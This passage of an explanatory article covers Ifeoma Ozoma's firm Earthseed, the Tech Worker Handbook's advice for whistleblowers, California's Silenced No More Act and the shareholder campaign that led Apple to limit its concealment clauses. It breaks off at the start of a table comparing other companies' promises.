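# Earthseed, Ifeoma Ozoma and the Tech Worker Handbook

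## What is Earthseed, and who founded and funded it?

Ifeoma Ozoma, an American public policy specialist, founded the consulting firm Earthseed in 2020 after she resigned from Pinterest and accused it of race and sex discrimination. Through the firm she published the Tech Worker Handbook, a free website for technology workers who are deciding whether to speak out about an employer. Earthseed also helped pass California's Silenced No More Act, an October 2021 law that limits the agreements employers can use to keep workers quiet about harassment and discrimination. The same work led to a shareholder campaign at technology companies to extend the law's protections beyond California.

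The Tech Worker Handbook's *Contributors* page describes Earthseed as a firm that advises individuals, organisations and companies on tech accountability, public policy, health misinformation and related communications. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*, Ozoma called the firm the umbrella for everything she had done since Pinterest. Her looser description probably fits better. Ozoma's title was founder and principal, and the firm's public descriptions mention no other staff. Some accounts credit Earthseed with the work on the California bill and others credit Ozoma personally, but in practice there is little difference.

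A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to managers, officials, the press or the public. In *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, Ozoma defines whistleblowing more broadly, as speaking up "in order to improve a situation for others". A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a worker from sharing specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids a worker from criticising the employer, even when the criticism is true. Both often appear in separation agreements, which workers sign when leaving a job, often in exchange for severance pay, and in settlement agreements, which end legal claims, often for money.

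In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or champions it. Senator Connie Leyva authored the Silenced No More Act, and Earthseed co-sponsored it with the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates.

### The dispute with Pinterest

Ozoma graduated from Yale in 2015 with a degree in political science. She then worked in policy at Google, then at Facebook, and then for about two years at Pinterest, where users collect and share images. At Pinterest she led the decision to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues, which was widely praised in 2019, and helped introduce the ban on anti-vaccination content.

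Ozoma said Pinterest underpaid her throughout this period. She spent a year asking for a raise to match the pay of colleagues with similar experience and responsibility, then hired a lawyer to negotiate her title and pay. As part of her policy work, she also proposed a content warning on posts by Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator. A colleague then worked with a right-wing group to publish her name, photographs and personal telephone number on extremist websites, and she received death threats. Ozoma alleged that Pinterest neither helped her remove the information nor punished the employee responsible. She said the last straw was a performance review in which a manager criticised the language she had used about plantation weddings.

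Ozoma resigned from Pinterest in May 2020 and filed a complaint with the California Department of Fair Employment and Housing, which handled workplace discrimination claims. In June, during nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd, Pinterest declared its support for Black lives. Ozoma thought the declaration was empty. She broke an NDA and went public alongside Aerica Shimizu Banks, a colleague who had also resigned and filed a complaint with the state. They alleged that Pinterest had paid them unfairly and retaliated when they pressed for change, and that it was a hostile place for Black women to work. Pinterest replied that it had investigated their complaints thoroughly and was confident it had treated both of them fairly.

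Ozoma's claim ended in a settlement, and she and Banks each received less than a year's severance pay. That August, Pinterest employees walked out in protest at the company's treatment of women, particularly women of colour. In December the company agreed to a $22.5 million settlement with Françoise Brougher, its former chief operating officer, who is white and had sued for sex discrimination. Ozoma called that settlement a "slap in the face", and others in the industry, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, saw a racist disparity in how Pinterest had treated the three women. The sums are not strictly comparable, because a chief operating officer has far more pay to lose than a policy manager, and Brougher had filed a lawsuit while the other two had filed agency complaints. But Ozoma and Banks had spoken out first, which plausibly made Brougher's position easier.

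A larger settlement came from a lawsuit by the Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island, a pension fund and Pinterest shareholder, which alleged that executives had enabled a toxic culture of discrimination. The fund based its case on Ozoma and Banks's allegations. Pinterest settled in November 2021 and committed $50 million to diversity, equity and inclusion efforts at the company. Settlements ended both lawsuits and Ozoma's own claim, so no court decided whether the discrimination had taken place.

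### The name and the approach

The name Earthseed comes from *Parable of the Sower*, a novel by the American science fiction writer Octavia Butler. In the novel, Earthseed is a political and religious movement whose central tenet is that God is change. *Breaking the Code of Silence* (Ozoma and De Angelis, 2026) discusses what Ozoma took from it: things will change in any case, people have some part in how they change, and a person who cannot change everything can still work on the small things within reach. For Ozoma, those were laws, because her degree and her jobs had taught her how legislators make them. She listed Hollywood and the presidency among the things she could not change.

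The same outlook made her impatient with publicity. On the Handbook's front page, Ozoma welcomes attention to the industry's wrongdoing but says that it is only attention until it brings real change for workers. She was blunter with Hendrix in November 2021, telling him that "hearings are not bills". A few weeks earlier, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had come forward with internal documents that the press called the Facebook Papers. Ozoma told Hendrix that she had asked several of the organisations prominent in that coverage to support the Silenced No More Act, and that most were not interested. She did not name them, so this is her word alone, but it shows that she judged her allies by whether they would help with a bill.

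The Handbook also began as a response to a practical need. Ozoma estimated that in the year and a half after she went public, she received thousands of messages by LinkedIn, e-mail, text and Instagram from technology workers, doctors, lawyers and government employees. She assumed that many more people wanted advice but did not feel able to write to a stranger. She told Hendrix that the information they needed was not new, but nobody had put it in one place. When Hendrix described her as an example of what can go right when someone speaks out, Ozoma answered that she had lost her job and her health insurance.

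In the 2026 conversation, De Angelis recalls Ozoma's point that money moved companies to act in her case, because shareholders end up paying for lawsuits, and that racism and sex discrimination did not move them by themselves. The Rhode Island suit is a fair example of this. Ozoma's point also helps explain why Earthseed, a firm with a background in public policy, turned to shareholders as soon as its bill had passed.

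### The money

The Handbook's only funder on record is Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. It is the only name under the heading "Funder" on the contributors page. Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*, a report from the day the site opened, also mentions it, as does Whistleblowing International Network's *Tech Worker Handbook Launch* (2021), a notice from one of Ozoma's partners in the project. On the Handbook's front page, Ozoma thanks people at "supporting foundations", and the plural could hint at other donors. But the two people she names there, Sarah Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams, both worked at Omidyar Network.

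In June 2020, within days of Ozoma and Banks going public, Omidyar Network's *Why we're investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker* (Drinkwater, 2020) argued that much of the change the industry needed would come from people inside it who spoke up and pushed back. The following February, one day after Leyva introduced the bill in Sacramento, Drinkwater and Williams hosted an event with Ozoma as the featured speaker. The event's slides, *Tech Whistleblowing* (Omidyar Network, 2021), set out two kinds of support for whistleblowers: a set of resource guides, which became the Handbook, and a relief fund to help people who had lost their jobs pay for therapy and health insurance. Omidyar Network was still working out the fund's scope.

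The funder, Omidyar Network, was not neutral, since it says on the same slides that it grew up alongside technology companies "whose dominance we now challenge". *How Is "Omidyarism" Faring in an Age of Splashy Tech Giving?*, a January 2022 article, adds that Omidyar Network also funded Lioness, the storytelling platform behind the Handbook's media guide, and that Luminate, a separate organisation with Omidyar money, helped to cover travel and communications costs for Haugen's team. A company facing a disclosure might use these ties to question the Handbook's independence. Ozoma says that Drinkwater and Williams gave her the time and respect to do the work honestly and independently, and nothing in the record contradicts her.

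How much Omidyar Network paid is another matter. One of the February slides contains a pledge that "funding and all contributions must be clearly stated". The Handbook keeps that pledge as far as the funder's name goes, but gives no figure, and the funder's own records do not readily supply one:

| Record | What it covers | Entry for Earthseed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the foundation's grants list | 2020 | None |
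| Foundation's tax return | 2022 | None |
| Omidyar Network's list of current investments | Approvals up to March 2024 | None |

The 2020 list comes from InfluenceWatch, which reproduces the grants of Omidyar Network's charitable foundation, Omidyar Network Fund. It includes payments as small as $44, so a grant to Earthseed would not have been left out for being too small. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF* (2025), the return for the tax year 2022, has no entry for Earthseed between Duke University and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project. The list of current investments on Omidyar Network's website is weaker evidence because it leaves out completed grants, and a grant for a website that opened in October 2021 may well have been complete by 2024. None of the three sources covers all of the foundation's giving in 2021, the most likely year for the payment.

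Another possible explanation is that the money came from Omidyar Network's limited liability company, which invests in for-profit businesses, rather than from its charitable foundation, which makes grants. The 2022 article points out that donors who give through such a company need not disclose what they give, so the payment could have left no public trace if Earthseed was a for-profit business, as consulting firms usually are. This is a guess, and the 2020 list is a reason for caution. It includes $310,000 for McKinsey & Company and more than $1 million for Dalberg Consulting, so the foundation evidently did pay consultancies. The payment could also have gone through an intermediary under another name.

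Earthseed offered advice, so the rest of its income presumably came from clients. Their names and what they paid are not public, so it is impossible to tell how much Omidyar money, client fees and Ozoma's own savings each contributed to her work on the bill and with shareholders.

### After Earthseed

Ozoma is now Director of Technology Policy for Kapor Center Advocacy, where she works on industry accountability and legislation, according to her staff biography, Kapor Center's *Ifeoma Ozoma*. The biography places Earthseed before that job, stating that she "was the Founder of Earthseed". Ozoma and De Angelis give the same current post in January 2026. Ozoma has also been director of tech accountability at the Center on Race and Digital Justice at the University of California, Los Angeles.

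It is less clear whether the firm still exists. Neither biography mentions a closure, and a founder can take a salaried job without dissolving her company. The Handbook's contributors page describes Earthseed in the present tense, but it also describes what the Silenced No More Act "will allow", so the text must date from about the time of the launch and doesn't show whether the firm exists today. Earthseed appears to be no longer Ozoma's main work, and its legal status is unconfirmed.

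The documentary *My NDA*, by Juliane Dressner and Miriam Shor, played at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026. It follows Ozoma and two other people as they expose how employers use non-disclosure agreements, and it covers her dispute with Pinterest and her work on the California law.

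## What does the Tech Worker Handbook advise?

The Tech Worker Handbook launched on 6 October 2021 with four guides, on the law, the press, security and the experiences of earlier whistleblowers. Ozoma meant it for everyone who works in the industry, whether employed directly or through a contractor. Her examples include senior engineers, sales managers, warehouse handlers, content moderators, custodians and people who prepare food. Anyone may repost or adapt the text under a Creative Commons licence, provided they credit the source and share their version on the same terms.

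Ozoma states that the Handbook is neither a set of instructions nor a call to blow the whistle. The guides mostly fit that description. Much of the legal guide is questions and quoted opinions, and some of the opinions conflict. Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers, tells workers to avoid drawing attention at their company for as long as possible. In the same list of lessons, Ozoma says that going on the record was her biggest protection against retaliation. Both could be right about the cases they know, so a worker has to decide which case is more like their own.

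### The first steps

The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers who have gone to the press, compiled the legal guide. According to its *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*, staff spent months interviewing lawyers and whistleblowers, including Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who had exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. The downloadable version of the guide, The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook*, sets out three first steps for a worker who has seen wrongdoing: make a personal assessment, understand the options, and talk to the right lawyer and ally.

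Suppose Maya, a technician, tests batteries for a publicly traded company that makes smart speakers. Some batteries overheat, and she discovers a manager has removed the failed tests from a safety report. Following the handbook, she would start by considering 51 questions about her aims, the process, emotional support, legal help, employment, money, anonymity and going public. They include whether she could accept a disclosure that changed nothing, whether she could live with never working in the industry again, and what would happen to her immigration status if she lost her job. She does not need a positive answer to all of them.

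The hardest question for Maya may be whether her job lets her see enough to be sure, since another team might have fixed the fault after her tests. The guide suggests asking trusted colleagues neutral questions, such as whether something seems off or could create liability, away from company property and software. This is still risky, because a colleague may tell management.

The budget template is the most concrete part of the assessment. A worker enters professional and personal costs, savings and likely income for three years. The worked example starts with $18,000 in savings and ends the first year $164,390 short, mainly because one lawyer charges $192,000 for a single month. Over three years the shortfall is $135,430. Without that bill, the worker would finish with $56,570, so the fee arrangement affects the result more than anything else in the example. The example also puts health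 insurance at zero in all three years, which is odd because Ozoma, who created the handbook, had lost her own.

Maya might avoid such a bill by finding a lawyer who works on contingency, taking a share of any money recovered and nothing if the case fails. The Signals Network gives typical shares of 30 to 40 percent, and advises workers to bring a short written summary and a dated timeline to the first meeting. Its opening steps list finding a lawyer third, but Ozoma's first lesson is to see one as soon as possible. The guide's timelines for reward programmes also put finding a lawyer first, if possible before any report inside the company. Maya should probably follow the timelines, since some filing deadlines fall only months after the incident.

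### Regulators, rewards and evidence

Maya's second step is to work out which authority would care. The guide's table of options covers ten routes, including the press and civil society organisations. For the six government programmes that pay rewards, it gives the kinds of wrongdoing, the likely duration, the chance of staying anonymous and the possible reward. The other four entries are less complete.

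Maya could report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, because a public company that hides a serious defect may also be misleading its investors. An SEC case typically takes three to ten years, and the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. If federal agencies had bought the speakers, she could also consider the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for defrauding it and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. She could continue that lawsuit even if the government declined to join, whereas an SEC tip doesn't lead to a case unless the agency decides to act.

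Few people collect a reward. The SEC received more than 6,900 tips in 2020 and paid 39 whistleblowers, although many of those payments would have been for tips from earlier years. Devine and his co-author Tarek Maassarani compare the odds to those of winning the lottery.

More seriously for someone in Maya's position, the table has no entry for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods, though it has one for the federal agency that handles vehicle defects. It also omits discrimination agencies, so a worker with a complaint like Ozoma's would not find the route she took there. The selection leans towards programmes that pay rewards, possibly because Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers in those programmes, supplied the timelines and several of the quoted experts. They have real expertise, but lawyers paid on contingency have little reason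 to dwell on routes that produce no money.

Maya will need proof whichever route she chooses. The lawyers in the guide tell workers to keep a dated journal, store evidence off work devices, and photograph relevant e-mails with a personal phone instead of forwarding them. Workers should also take only material that their job already lets them see, the lawyers say. Mary Inman, a partner at Constantine Cannon, describes one client who got into trouble for downloading an entire database and another who faced criminal charges for stealing a boss's password. The guide also recounts how Google fired Margaret Mitchell, co-leader of its Ethical AI team, in February 2021 after she used an automated script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from her work e-mail. Google accused her of taking confidential documents.

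According to the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn, courts that deal with copied documents consider how the worker obtained them, who saw them, what they contained and why the worker took them. They also consider the employer's confidentiality policy and whether the worker could have obtained the material without violating that policy. Maya would be in a fairly strong position if she photographed test results she had produced herself and showed them only to her lawyer and the SEC. Searching her manager's files for more would weaken her position.

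### Anonymity or publicity

Maya can submit an SEC tip anonymously through a lawyer, although the agency may have to identify her later if it needs her as a witness. If she sues under the False Claims Act, she is not guaranteed anonymity, but the court keeps the case under seal at first, so the company may not learn her name for several years. While the case is sealed, she is not allowed to discuss it with journalists.

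The failed tests could identify Maya even if the agency kept her name secret, because only a few people have seen them. As Devine says, "So often, the evidence is your signature." The questions on anonymity are whether the documents are enough without her explanation, whether anyone could trace them to her, and whether staying hidden would preserve her access to new evidence. The questions on publicity cover her family's finances, attacks on her character and the loss of witnesses who would have helped her quietly. Devine thinks that either choice can work and that the worst approach is to remain half-anonymous. Maya could reasonably begin with a confidential tip, because she can still go public later but can't become anonymous again once she has.

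### Non-disclosure agreements

Maya signed an NDA when she was hired. If she leaves, the company may offer her severance pay in return for signing another NDA with a non-disparagement clause. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* draws on the news site Insider's July 2021 review of 36 agreements from technology companies. Some never expired, and every separation agreement among them contained a non-disparagement clause. More than two-thirds of the workers who shared their agreements were unsure what they were forbidden to say.

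Peter Rukin, a lawyer who represents employees, explains on the same page that clauses protecting proprietary business information are legitimate, while clauses that cover a worker's experience of the job more broadly may be less enforceable. An employer cannot enforce a term that stops a worker from reporting a violation of federal law to the government. An SEC regulation forbids anyone to obstruct such reports to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and by 2021 the SEC had fined ten companies over such contract language. Workers can also talk to their own lawyers without breaching an agreement, though Devine makes an exception for classified government information.

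Terms that a court would reject still keep people quiet. Ozoma says this is because workers fear the dispute more than the verdict. They would have to hire a lawyer, miss work to give evidence and pay for childcare, and might lose their current job because of the absences. Jodi Short, a law professor who has studied NDAs, adds that many unenforceable agreements never reach a court, because the threat is enough for most employees. Many of those who do fight have to use private arbitration, so no judge publicly strikes out the term, and the company can put it in the next contract. Rukin says that in his cases technology companies typically do not sue employees for breaching NDAs. That should reassure Maya a little, but it also fits Short's account, since a company does not need to sue if its threats already keep employees quiet.

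Some workers also stay silent because they misunderstand their NDAs. In a 2020 poll on Blind, an anonymous message board, nearly 40 percent of technology workers who had signed NDAs believed that they could not discuss injustices at work, which was wrong in many states.

The Tech Worker Handbook then goes too far in the other direction. It contains the flat statement that NDAs are not binding on information related to a crime or "manifestly in the public interest". The legal authorities quoted around that sentence concern reports to the government, and none of them establishes a general right to tell the public. The options table in the downloadable guide gives much more cautious answers, which depend on who receives the information:

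| Who receives the information | Does it breach an NDA? |
|---|---|
| SEC, or the commodities regulator | No |
| Justice Department, under the False Claims Act | Probably not |
| Tax, vehicle safety or money-laundering authorities | Probably not |
| Civil society organisation | No, if a whistleblower law protects the disclosure |
| Press | Usually yes |

The guide's account of injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, supports the same conclusion. A company that suspects a disclosure can ask a judge to block it, and the worker may need lawyers ready to show that the information is in the public interest. Making that argument in court costs money, and the worker may lose. Maya's batteries could burn down a house, so information about them is clearly in the public interest. But if she relied on that one sentence and called a newspaper, she could face a lawsuit that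 a report to the SEC would probably have avoided. The broad claim is sound for most reports to government, but it is unsafe to rely on when going to the press.

### The press, security and stories guides

Lioness, which Business Insider described as a public relations firm that connects employees with journalists, wrote the media guide. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Media* prepares sources for the possibility of becoming public figures and tells them to bring evidence, because news publishers have to stand behind what they assert as fact. The legal guide's chapter on the press covers more of the mechanics. People use terms such as "off the record" and "on background" differently, so a source should agree on their meaning with the journalist before saying anything. Journalists also have to put allegations to the company before publishing, and Maya should ask when that will happen. Shultz advises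 against going to a reporter as the first step.

The security guide has two authors with quite different outlooks. Matt Mitchell, a hacker and security researcher, covers information security in *Security* and assumes that every employer tracks its workers in some way. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Before You Need It* is for people who have seen nothing wrong yet. It advises them to keep work and personal devices apart, keep their own phones off the office wi-fi, and treat a company laptop as if someone had hacked it. The page also suggests asking colleagues in legal, personnel or IT what monitoring the company uses, but notes that asking could put the worker on a surveillance list.

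The Tech Worker Handbook's *When It's Time to Take a Stand* is for a worker in Maya's position. It suggests running a file through software that computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Maya could post the string publicly on the day she photographs the test results and later show that she had the same photograph by that date. The page presents this as verifying authenticity, which is too strong, because a hash shows that a file has not changed since that date, and a forged document can be hashed too. The page's warning that retaliation may be delayed is more useful, since some employers have waited several business quarters before acting.

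Dee Neely of Elite Strategy Global, who spent 28 years with the United States Secret Service, wrote the Tech Worker Handbook's part on physical safety. The death threats against Ozoma show why the subject belongs there. *Threats of Disruptive Behavior or Disorderly Conduct* covers stalking, harassment, persistent journalists and violent protests. Its advice to vary daily routes and document each incident is sensible. But it advises workers who are harassed at work to go to their direct supervisor, who may be the person they reported. It is safer for a whistleblower to follow Mitchell's section, which advises readers to question whether official channels are fair.

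The Whistleblowing International Network, an association of organisations that support whistleblowers, assembled the stories guide. Its contributors include Clarissa Redwine, a former Kickstarter employee. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Stories* presents whistleblowers in their own words, but only those who went public or were prepared to. People who reported anonymously and stayed hidden are missing, probably unavoidably, though Maya would most need their accounts when choosing between going public and reporting anonymously.

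### Upkeep and reach

Ozoma called the Handbook a living document, but much of it still describes American law in 2021. The legal guide presents the Treasury's reward programme for reports of money laundering as new and discusses what the Biden administration might do about vehicle safety rules. In mid-2026, the contributors page still described the Silenced No More Act in the future tense. More seriously for readers, the page on NDAs does not mention the Act, so a Californian whose employer had silenced her about harassment could read the whole page without learning about it. Ozoma helped to pass the Act, which has been in force since January 2022.

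Some of the handbook's details needed checking even when it launched. The press chapter lists 15 states that require everyone's consent to record a conversation, at least in some circumstances, but the glossary lists 11. Michigan is on only one list. The Signals Network tells workers to consult a lawyer before recording anyone, which is the only safe way to use either list.

There appear to be no public usage figures for the Handbook or independent evaluations of it. Its success would also be hard to measure, because a worker who read the 51 questions and sensibly decided to stay quiet would leave no record.

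The clearest sign of the handbook's influence is that The Signals Network built on it. At the 2021 launch, the organisation announced plans with Amnesty International for legal resources in other countries that are key technology hubs. Its *TSN announces new tech whistleblowing guides for U.K., Ireland* (2023) introduced editions written with experts in each country's law. The British edition, *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing*, repeats Ozoma's description of the intended readers almost word for word. The organisation's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides* credits her as the "visionary and lead designer" of the American original and notes that workers in any industry can use the guides. By mid-2026 the series covered the United States, Britain and Ireland.

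## What did the Silenced No More Act change, and how far did it spread?

When Ozoma went public about Pinterest in June 2020, California law protected only part of what she had to say. After the #MeToo movement, the state had limited the use of NDAs in settlements, but only for claims about sex, and Ozoma's claims were also about race. Constantine Cannon's *2021 Whistleblower of the Year Candidate* quotes her as saying in the New York Times that "only one part of my identity was protected".

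The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing, traces the gap to two laws from 2018. SB 820, which Leyva also authored, banned settlement terms that hid the facts of sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but only if the worker had already filed a claim in court or with a government agency. SB 1300 stopped employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts as a condition of getting or keeping a job or receiving a raise or bonus. Signing a separation agreement isn't a condition of any of these, so employers could still pay departing workers to stay silent.

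According to the committee, SB 820 would have covered Ozoma if her claims had been about sex alone. That may overstate the law's reach, since SB 820 applied only to settlements of filed claims. If her NDA was part of an ordinary separation agreement, the second gap applied, and SB 820 may not have protected even her claims about sex.

### How the bill passed

Leyva introduced SB 331 in February 2021 to close both gaps. She and the three sponsors, including Earthseed, used Ozoma's case to show why the bill was necessary. The committee listed 35 other supporters, mostly unions and civil rights groups. One was the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

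A reporter for Michigan Public's *'It Really Is A Gag Order'* (2021) contacted Pinterest and other major Silicon Valley companies about the bill that March, and none replied. Veena Dubal, a professor of labour law, said she could not imagine their public relations staff openly opposing such a bill, even though the law might damage the reputation of companies with cultures of harassment. Pinterest later supported the bill.

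The open opposition came from business associations, but the bill passed both chambers by wide margins. LegiScan's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021) records a vote of 58 to 13 in the Assembly on 26 August and a final vote of 30 to 8 in the Senate on 30 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 7 October, the day after the Handbook's launch.

### Settlement agreements

SB 331, the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), amends two statutes. The first, section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure, governs settlements of claims already filed in court or with a government agency. SB 331 extended its protection from claims based on sex to claims based on any ground in California's discrimination law, including race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It made the same change for tenants who bring claims against landlords.

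A settlement can no longer stop the worker from disclosing facts about the harassment, discrimination or retaliation behind such a claim. Any term that does so is void, and a judge may not order the same restriction. For the newly protected grounds, these rules apply only to agreements made on or after 1 January 2022, so they did not void the NDAs in older settlements about race.

The parties can still keep the settlement amount secret. The worker can also ask for a term that hides their identity, unless a public official or government agency is a party to the settlement. The employer has no matching right to hide its own name or the accused manager's.

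SB 820 had banned terms that "prevent" disclosure, and SB 331 also bans terms that "restrict" it. The committee's analysts illustrated the loophole in the earlier wording with a hypothetical lawyer who allows disclosure only at midnight on the summit of Everest, in the company of an albino gibbon.

A larger loophole remains because Section 1001 applies only after the worker files a claim. A company that settles a dispute before then can still include an NDA. The committee knew this and did not change the rule.

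### Employment and separation agreements

The second statute, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, covers agreements that workers sign to get or keep a job, to receive a raise or bonus, or when they leave. SB 331 added the agreements signed on leaving. The range of protected subjects is much wider than in section 1001, because it includes any conduct, such as harassment or discrimination, that the worker has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful.

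An employer may still use an NDA or a non-disparagement clause. But if the clause restricts what a worker can disclose about workplace conditions, the agreement must contain a carve-out, a sentence that exempts certain subjects. The prescribed sentence begins "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts". Employers can change the wording slightly but not the substance. A clause that breaks these rules is unenforceable.

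For separation agreements, the employer must also tell the worker about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The worker may sign sooner, but the employer may not use threats or better terms to get an earlier signature.

Suppose Maya, the battery technician, works in California and resigns. The company offers her $30,000 to sign a separation agreement. She would give up her legal claims, keep company information confidential, and promise not to disparage the company or reveal the sum. Her manager had made derogatory remarks about colleagues from India and removed the failed battery tests from the safety report. The agreement contains the carve-out.

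| What Maya wants to tell a journalist | May she? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager made derogatory remarks about Indian colleagues | Yes | She has reasonable cause to believe this was unlawful harassment |
| Her manager removed failed tests from the safety report | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it was illegal | The protection is not limited to discrimination |
| The chemical formula of the batteries | No | It is a trade secret |
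| The speakers sound tinny and the chief executive dresses badly | No | Neither is against the law |
| The company paid her $30,000 | No | The sum may stay secret |

Leyva's amended wording protects a worker like Maya even if a court later finds that the remarks she reported were too mild to count as harassment, as long as she reasonably believed that they were harassment. The Act also lets Maya give up her right to sue over the discrimination and still describe it in public.

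The batteries are a harder case. If they overheat but nobody falsified a report or broke a safety rule, the danger may be legal, in which case the company can hold Maya to her promise of silence. The Act protects talk about illegal conduct, so it does little for a worker who sees a serious risk that no law forbids. Maya could still report to a regulator under separate whistleblower protections.

Maya could also have less protection if she had complained about the remarks to the personnel department before leaving. Section 12964.5 doesn't apply to a negotiated settlement of a discrimination claim that the worker has filed in court, with an agency, in arbitration or through the employer's own complaint process. A settlement counts as negotiated if the worker agreed to it voluntarily, received something of value and had the chance to consult a lawyer. If Maya had filed her claim in court or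 with an agency, section 1001 would still protect her right to disclose the facts. If she had only complained internally, neither section would protect that right, and the company could pay her to stay silent.

### The employers' objections

A coalition of thirteen business and trade organisations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that the bill would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements". Employers do not have to offer severance pay, but they do so in return for a promise not to sue and to protect company secrets and their reputation. The coalition argued that without these benefits employers would stop offering it, and workers would lose money just as they lost their jobs.

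Leyva amended the bill to address much of this. The final text explicitly allows employers to obtain a release of claims, protect trade secrets and keep the amount of severance confidential. The coalition had worried that workers who could compare severance payments would resent the differences and start new disputes. It had also complained, reasonably, that the original bill's phrase "potentially unlawful" could describe almost any conduct. Leyva replaced that phrase with the reasonable cause test already used in California's whistleblower law.

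The committee conceded that an employer's money would buy somewhat less protection for its reputation. But it doubted that the loss was large, since most workers could not pay much in damages and a company that sued one would draw attention to the allegations. This reply is weak because the same analysis describes the "powerful deterrent effect" of non-disparagement clauses, even legally defective ones, and a clause that frightens workers into silence is valuable to an employer with something to hide. A better answer is that the state had decided employers should not be able to buy silence about illegal conduct.

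The coalition also predicted that employers would delay severance offers until a worker had made a formal complaint, because the bill allowed more secrecy after that point. The final text leaves that incentive in place for internal complaints. The coalition's remaining objections were that the bill would mainly benefit trial lawyers and expose employers to expensive lawsuits. The committee recorded both objections but said little in reply.

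Some employers' lawyers were still uneasy after the amendments. Kanter and Yeyni (2021) warned in *The end of non-disparagement clauses in employment settlement agreements?* that the bill might threaten the validity of non-disparagement clauses. The clauses remained valid, but only when they covered lawful conduct or were part of settlements that section 12964.5 exempts.

### Other states and Congress

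Ozoma had hoped from the start that the bill would lead to others in New York, elsewhere and perhaps in Congress. Washington State was the first to follow, and its own Silenced No More Act took effect in June 2022. It covers illegal discrimination, harassment and retaliation, sexual assault, and wage and hour violations. It also applies to settlements whether or not the worker has filed a claim, which closes the loophole in California's law.

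Congress passed a much narrower law. The Speak Out Act, which President Biden signed in December 2022, stops courts from enforcing an NDA or non-disparagement clause in a sexual harassment or sexual assault dispute if the worker signed it before the dispute arose. It does not cover racial discrimination or agreements signed to settle a dispute, so it would have done almost nothing for a worker outside California and Washington with a case like Ozoma's.

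### The shareholder campaign

While the California bill was still moving through the legislature, Ozoma began looking for a way to reach workers in other states. As she explained to Hinchliffe (2022) in *Microsoft is the latest company to drop NDAs*, she told companies they would have to follow the new rules for their Californian staff anyway, so they might as well follow them for everyone. She and Meredith Benton, the founder of Whistle Stop Capital, approached about seven large technology companies through the Transparency in Employment Agreements Coalition.

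Their main tool was the shareholder proposal, a resolution that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Ozoma thought that earlier proposals on the subject had failed because nobody had explained to shareholders how they would benefit. The coalition therefore made a financial case, aimed particularly at Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, the asset managers whose votes often decide the result. It argued that hidden discrimination could surface all at once and lead to lawsuits, staff departures and a damaged reputation, with Pinterest as the obvious example.

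In September 2021, Nia Impact Capital, an investment firm in Oakland, California, submitted a shareholder proposal asking Apple's board for a public report on the risks of "concealment clauses". The term covered arbitration agreements, NDAs and non-disparagement clauses that limited discussion of unlawful acts. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at media and technology companies, publicised the proposal.

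Apple asked the SEC to let it leave the proposal off the ballot. It argued that its business conduct policy already let employees speak freely about working conditions, and that it was "not aware" of any use of concealment clauses. Shortly afterwards, Cher Scarlett, a former Apple employee, made public a separation agreement Apple had asked her to sign. According to Nia Impact Capital's *Apple Exempt Solicitation*, which urged other shareholders to vote for the proposal, the agreement contained both kinds of clause and a $10,000 penalty for each breach. Treasurers from eight states called on the SEC to investigate, according to The Irish Times' *Apple to end employee gagging clauses after activist campaign* (2022).

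In December 2021 SEC staff refused Apple's request, finding that its policies did "not compare favorably" with what the proposal asked for. The vote went ahead on 4 March 2022.

The proposal passed narrowly. *Risks Associated with Use of Concealment Clauses at APPLE INC*, a record kept by the international investor network PRI, puts support at 50.04 percent. A later shareholder filing on PRI's website gives 50.4 percent of the shares voted for or against, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The result was an unusual defeat for Apple's board, which had recommended a vote against. Such votes do not usually bind a company, and according to Governance Intelligence, the investors complained a year later that no Apple director had agreed to meet them.

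Apple published the report, *Our Commitment to an Open and Collaborative Workplace*, on 9 December 2022, with help from outside lawyers. Talent Canada reported the company's promise that if an agreement restricted an employee or independent contractor from discussing harassment, discrimination or conduct they believed to be unlawful, Apple would "not enforce those restrictions". The company also promised future improvements and clarifications. Nia said the change also covered workers outside the United States.

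Headlines announced the end of Apple's gag clauses, which slightly overstated its promise not to enforce them. The old clauses may remain in contracts, and a former employee who never hears about the policy may go on obeying them. Apple conceded less on arbitration than on speech. It said that workers could take harassment and discrimination claims to court, but Business Insider India's *Apple to let employees talk about harassment at work freely* quotes its warning that other claims, such as those over wages, might still have to go to arbitration. Apple also did not admit that anything had been wrong. AppleInsider's *Apple's internal report says that it doesn't stifle employee speech* reports its position that it already did more than the law required.

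### What other companies promised

Most of the other companies moved before Apple did, and their promises differ considerably:

| Company | Promise or statement | What workers may discuss |
|---|---|---|
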